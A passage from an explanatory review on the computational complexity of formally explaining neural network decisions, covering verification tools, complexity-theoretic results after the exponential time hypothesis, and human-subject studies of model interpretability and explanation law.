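The first and last columns both contain minimal reasons, but on the fully connected digit network these average 280 and 224 features, which shows that minimal reasons on trained networks are not always minimum. Neither tool looks for the minimum reason, and these results don't show how much smaller it would be. Even a reason of 224 features covers more than a quarter of the image, and its guarantee holds only for small changes in the other pixels.

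Boumazouza and colleagues applied FAME to a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has shortcut connections between layers and classifies small colour photographs. They believe the resulting explanations are the first formal ones for such an architecture. They acknowledge that the bounds FAME uses loosen as networks get deeper, and they describe exact methods as currently intractable for such networks.

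### What verifiers are asked to handle

Every call in the deletion loop is a verification query, so advances in verification also improve explanation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen tools and 3,618 queries on 553 networks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound with linear bounds on a GPU. Vibecheck came second; its developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

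The benchmarks differ widely in size. Each average time limit below is the benchmark's total time allowance divided by its number of queries.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 minutes |
| SAT ReLU, a test for verifiers | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 seconds |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
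| Photographs, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool gets no points for a query it doesn't finish in time. Participants also chose the main benchmarks by vote, which may favour problems that current tools can handle.

Computing an explanation takes more computation than answering a single query, because a deletion loop makes one query per input. At 100 seconds per query, the loop could take 85 hours for a CIFAR-100 network with 3,072 inputs, but at most about ten minutes for the collision-avoidance network, which has five. The number of features can therefore matter as much as the size of the network. The size of the input region also matters. Many benchmark queries cover small changes to an image, whereas a sufficient reason in the full sense must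 hold for any values of the free pixels.

Explanations computed with a verifier are usually exact only for a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in use rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues found that inputs very close to the decision boundary can get different labels depending on the software that runs the network. For 2026, they stopped accepting counterexamples that work only within a numerical tolerance as proof that a property fails. Some entrants also have modes that do not provide proofs. NNV, for example, has a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

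### Why trained networks can be easier than the worst case

The networks in the hardness proofs have many undecided units at once, but restricting the inputs to a small box can leave none undecided. In the Vertex Cover network, each hidden unit computes $\text{relu}(1 - x_u - x_v)$. If the features can range from 0 to 1, the sum inside the relu ranges from −1 to 1, so every unit is undecided. If the input is all zeros and each feature can rise only to 0.4, the sum is never below 0.2. Every unit is therefore on, so the network is linear throughout the box and no search is necessary.

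A small box can still contain a hard instance, because multiplying the first layer's weights by ten shrinks the hard region to a tenth of its width. The verifiers rely on the fact that slight changes to a trained network's input usually switch few units on or off, which no theorem guarantees.

Many queries are also easy to answer. If a feature clearly matters, a gradient search often finds an input with the other label in moments, which settles the query. Bounds that are quick to compute are enough for features that clearly don't matter, and the hard queries are about the features in between.

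SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, shows how far the easy methods go. It runs a gradient search, then computes linear bounds, and gives up if neither settles the query. It never splits a unit, yet it finished ninth of thirteen. The four tools ranked below it entered fewer benchmarks, so its rank slightly overstates its strength.

For the queries in between, verifiers try to avoid repeating work. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, borrows clause learning from SAT solvers. When a combination of "on" and "off" choices leads to a contradiction, the tool records which choices caused it and skips every later case that contains them. If a contradiction involves three units out of 50, it rules out an eighth of all on/off patterns. In the worst case, a solver may still go through exponentially many cases.

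### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not change these measurements. The NP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness results also still hold, because their proofs do not depend on the hypothesis and P versus NP is still open.

The new algorithms solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. As noted earlier, translating a network into such a formula can add too many variables for this to help. The standard method, the Tseitin encoding, turns the network into a circuit and adds a variable for every gate. Take a layer of 100 units that reads 784 yes/no pixels. It has 78,400 weights, and adding up the weighted pixels takes at least roughly as many gates. Trying every image takes $2^{784}$ runs of the network, and a bound that is subexponential in 78,400 or more variables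 need not improve on that.

Much smaller growth is enough to cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural formula for this condition has on the order of $n \log n$ variables for $n$ vertices, so the new bounds no longer give a subexponential algorithm in $n$.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every computation that guesses an answer and checks it. The nearest counterfactual can be found this way, but the saving is measured against the computation's running time. Running a network takes at least one step per nonzero weight, so the result again gives a bound in terms of the network's size rather than the number of features, which would be the useful measure.

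Exhaustive search may be close to the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of features, even for networks with one hidden layer. As shown earlier, finding a counterfactual in a network that represents a logical formula can settle whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is a conjunction of clauses of any length over $n$ variables, the network needs only $n$ features and one hidden unit per clause. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older conjecture about such formulas is still open. It states that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of all of them in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses. Finding counterfactuals in these networks that quickly would refute the conjecture.

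The special networks built from graphs did become easier to explain in theory. Translating Vertex Cover into 3-SAT increases the problem's size so little that the speed-up carries over, so the nearest counterfactual from the all-zeros input of a Vertex Cover network now has a subexponential algorithm in the number of features. Brunner and colleagues show that this algorithm probably cannot be improved much. They replace the refuted hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, under which Vertex Cover on $n$ vertices has no algorithm with running time $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The same limit applies to the network because it has one feature per vertex.

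The results on small explanations rest on an assumption about W[1] and W[2]. This assumption used to follow from the exponential time hypothesis but is now a separate conjecture, so the results have lost some indirect support. Fortnow stresses on the blog Computational Complexity that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, is not useful at practical input sizes. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm would start to outperform the best existing methods. After several improvements, the estimate is about $2^{420}$ clauses for counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the estimate is $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$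 variables.

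## Does a lower computational cost mean that people understand a model better?

Complexity classes describe how much work a computer must do to answer an explanation query, but they don't directly measure how well people understand a model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found "the definitive notion of interpretability". They study how well a formal notion of interpretability agrees with folk wisdom about a subjective one. That agreement supports the formal measure only if the folk wisdom is right, which Lipton (2016) doubts in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

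### The argument from cost

Someone who understands a decision should be able to say what would have changed it and which facts determined it. If P ≠ NP, there is no fast procedure for answering these questions for every ReLU network, so neither a person nor a tool can answer them reliably. For a linear classifier, a person can answer both from a sorted list of scores. By this argument, linear classifiers are easier to understand than ReLU networks.

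People may not need such answers to understand a model. The Vertex Cover network described earlier outputs 1 exactly when the chosen vertices touch every edge of a graph. A person can understand that rule completely and still be unable to find the nearest counterfactual for a large graph, because that requires finding the graph's smallest cover.

The argument also shows, at most, that queries requiring a lot of computation hinder understanding. To conclude that linear classifiers are more understandable, one must add the assumption that people can use the answers a computer finds with little computation, which needs to be tested in experiments with people.

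### People running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. The models had two to five made-up features. Participants first computed the output for one input, with the network's arithmetic laid out layer by layer. They then said what the output would be if one feature changed slightly. For this second task they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on each task.

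| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

On the second task, the result for the network was not significantly different from guessing. Logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on running the model, but they did on the second task and on both tasks combined. The folk ranking therefore has some experimental support.

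It is weak support for complexity classes, though. Both tasks amount to running a model, which takes polynomial time for all three families, so complexity classes give no reason to expect a difference. The networks were also small enough for a computer to go through every on/off pattern and answer the harder queries almost at once. Participants struggled with the arithmetic, so Slack and colleagues proposed a different measure, the number of operations needed to run the model on a given input. Participants took longer when there were more operations, sometimes over half an hour for a network, but their accuracy clearly fell with the operation count only for trees. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so the failures could be due to the size or the type of model.

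No published experiment appears to have tested whether the complexity class of an explanation query predicts human understanding. Slack and colleagues come closest. A direct test would have to give people software, ask them for something like the smallest change that reverses a decision, and increase the number of features. Five features are too few because a complexity class describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem.

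### The same model, shown in different ways

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and the screen either showed its weights or hid them. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight facts about each, and the same predictions. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model.

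People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even the people who saw no weights (a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance), although a computer can easily answer every query about an eight-feature linear model.

Better guesses about the model did not lead to better decisions. People followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predictions. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not see them. A second experiment with 750 participants and prices scaled down to a tenth gave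 the same result.

The researchers suspected information overload. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments removed most of the disadvantage of seeing the weights. So the harm came from how and when people received the information, which we couldn't predict from any property of the model class.

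*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why understanding a model may not help people catch its errors. It distinguishes knowing the model's boundary between labels from knowing the correct boundary. Explanations can teach a person the model's boundary, but they cannot improve the person's understanding of the correct boundary, or of the model's errors, unless the person brings relevant intuitions, such as that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment.

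### Answers that are too long to read

An answer can be easy to compute and still useless, like the 251-feature sufficient reason mentioned earlier. Two related studies measured how much harder length makes an explanation for readers. Both used sets of if-then rules about the tastes and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452 of them. Participants checked whether a recommendation was consistent with rules of two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the response time and had little effect on accuracy. At that rate, 251 lines would take about a quarter of an hour, although the study did not test more than ten.

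In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks, predicting the recommendation and saying whether a changed input would affect the recommendation's correctness. They recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of 367. An extra line added only about a second to response times, and the effect was statistically significant in just one of the two settings (the paper's text and table differ on which). Questions about a changed input took longest in most of the experiments, and people answered them less accurately than the prediction questions.

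Both studies excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task. Both also told the rest to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would tend to make them slower rather than less accurate.

Newly defined concepts slowed readers more than extra lines did. Each concept added roughly five to eight seconds, and people were faster when the rules included its full definition each time than when they used a name for it. Narayanan and colleagues compare such concepts to named nodes in a neural network. If the comparison holds, each hidden unit makes a network harder to understand, and a linear classifier has no hidden units. But this difficulty grows steadily with the number of units, and the data show no jump like the one from P to NP.

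The length of the shortest sufficient reason depends on which inputs get which label, not on how the model computes the labels. A ReLU network that makes the same decisions as the linear classifier therefore has the same 251-feature reason, though finding it may take far more work. This weakens length as an objection to comparing the two families, but the objection does show that people may not understand a model better just because explaining it takes little computation.

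When a guaranteed reason is too long to understand, a natural remedy is to accept a shorter one that occasionally fails. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and handle only four or five that interact. In their example, a guaranteed reason for a loan approval lists six conditions, including the age of the account and two years in employment. Income of at least $65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30% might be enough for 98% of applicants. As shown earlier, these shorter reasons are much easier to find for linear classifiers than for networks, so the need for readable reasons increases the linear classifier's advantage, at least in theory.

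### Features that mean nothing to the reader

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of "transparent" as applied to models. One is that a person can go through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails this test, and Lipton argues that it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Another meaning is that every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Models with heavily engineered or anonymous features fail this test.

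User ratings support the same conclusion. In a survey in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people found a linear model with 14 features harder to understand than a model with six visible contributions and an unexplained remainder that made up 10% of the prediction. The differences were small, and a remainder of 40% lowered the ratings.

Weights can mislead even when the features have clear names. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Correlated features cause a similar problem for the sorting algorithm. Suppose two yes/no features almost always agree and have weights 6 and −5. When both switch from 1 to 0, the sum falls by 1. The algorithm gives the first feature a score of 6 and may select it alone to flip, even though applicants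 whose two features differ are rare.

Complexity theory can account for the correlation by allowing only plausible inputs. As described earlier, the nearest-counterfactual query can then become NP-complete for linear classifiers too, so the measure reflects part of Lipton's objection. But it doesn't capture whether a feature means anything to people. An applicant told to "change feature 312" learns nothing if that feature is the output of some text-processing step, even though the answer solves the query.

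### Behaviour, mechanism and the worst case

All the queries, including the global ones, concern only which inputs get which label. Two models that give every input the same label therefore have the same counterfactuals and sufficient reasons, even if they work differently inside. The answers don't show an engineer what a hidden unit detects or why training produced it. Lipton would class these queries as *post-hoc* explanations, which can be useful without revealing the mechanism, and they are usually enough for a rejected applicant.

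The measure also describes worst cases, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular trained network is hard to explain. A bank that wants to know this about its own network would do better to run a verifier. The measure is more useful before training, when the bank is choosing a family of models and does not yet know which network it will get. Barceló and colleagues suggest refining the analysis with parameters that reflect practical difficulty more closely. The results on few hidden units, small weights and small explanations partly do this.

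The ranking also depends on the chosen query, and evidence from people suggests that this may not be a flaw in the measure. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the output of small neural networks with six features, using the weights of a linear approximation, the rules of a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most for judging wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most for classifying mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People also found it harder to choose a change that would reverse the output than to predict the output, although both tasks are in P for linear classifiers and trees. If no form of explanation is best for people on every task, it may be unreasonable to expect a single ranking of models.

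### Which explanations help people?

The queries with the most complexity results may not have the most useful answers. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups, totaling 236 people, who estimated house prices with an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got feature importance scores, one got a single counterfactual, and one got *interval* counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature.

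Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. It also chose to rely on the model more often, as long as all the facts about the house were visible. The groups given the other two types of explanation showed a trend in the same direction, and the three types did not differ significantly. When participants later had to predict the model's output without help, no group did better than any other, so there is no sign that the intervals taught people how the model works.

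Intervals were the only explanation with a significant benefit in this study, and how hard they are to check depends on the model. A guarantee for a whole range must hold for every input in it, much like a sufficient reason, so checking it is easy for a linear classifier but coNP-complete in general for a ReLU network.

People may not want the *nearest* counterfactual. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that common measures of quality did not match what users preferred. The researchers then interviewed 43 people to test, among other ideas, whether people weigh each change by how hard it would be for them. If they do, the relevant problem is the one where some changes count more than others, and sorting no longer works for linear classifiers.

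Sufficient reasons have had less direct testing. Bin Rawshan and colleagues review earlier experiments with Anchor, which produces approximate sufficient reasons. In one experiment, Anchor's rules made people's predictions more precise and took less effort, but LIME's weights did better in a broader study.

### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on specified high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Artelt and colleagues cite the Act as a reason to study which explanations are feasible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues quote a similar requirement in the EU's data protection regulation, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

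Neither text requires a nearest counterfactual or a minimum sufficient reason, so the NP-hardness of finding these optimal explanations does not by itself put a ReLU network in breach of the law. Artelt and colleagues suggest giving up the search for the best explanation where a reasonably good one is still useful. They add that some applications may need exact answers, and that not every type of model is suitable for those.

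The difficulty of checking an explanation depends more on what the bank promises than on which family its model belongs to. The bank can easily confirm that savings and a steady job would have led to approval. It is harder to prove that the missed payment and the lack of a job were enough to guarantee rejection, or that no change would have led to approval. With 20 yes/no features, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible applications, so many small credit models pose no difficulty. With hundreds of features, the bank needs a verifier, which may not finish.

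Settling for any valid counterfactual can also be unfair. A heuristic might tell one applicant to change four things when changing one would be enough, and tell a similar applicant to change only one. This may be legal, but a bank that wants to rule it out has a reason to prefer a linear classifier or a decision tree, because the nearest counterfactual can be found in polynomial time for both.

Lipton argues that people can contest decisions only if the explanations rest on falsifiable claims. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how small changes would affect it. With a linear model, the lawyer needs only the weights and a calculator. Even so, more than a third of participants in their study miscalculated the output of a logistic regression with at most five features.
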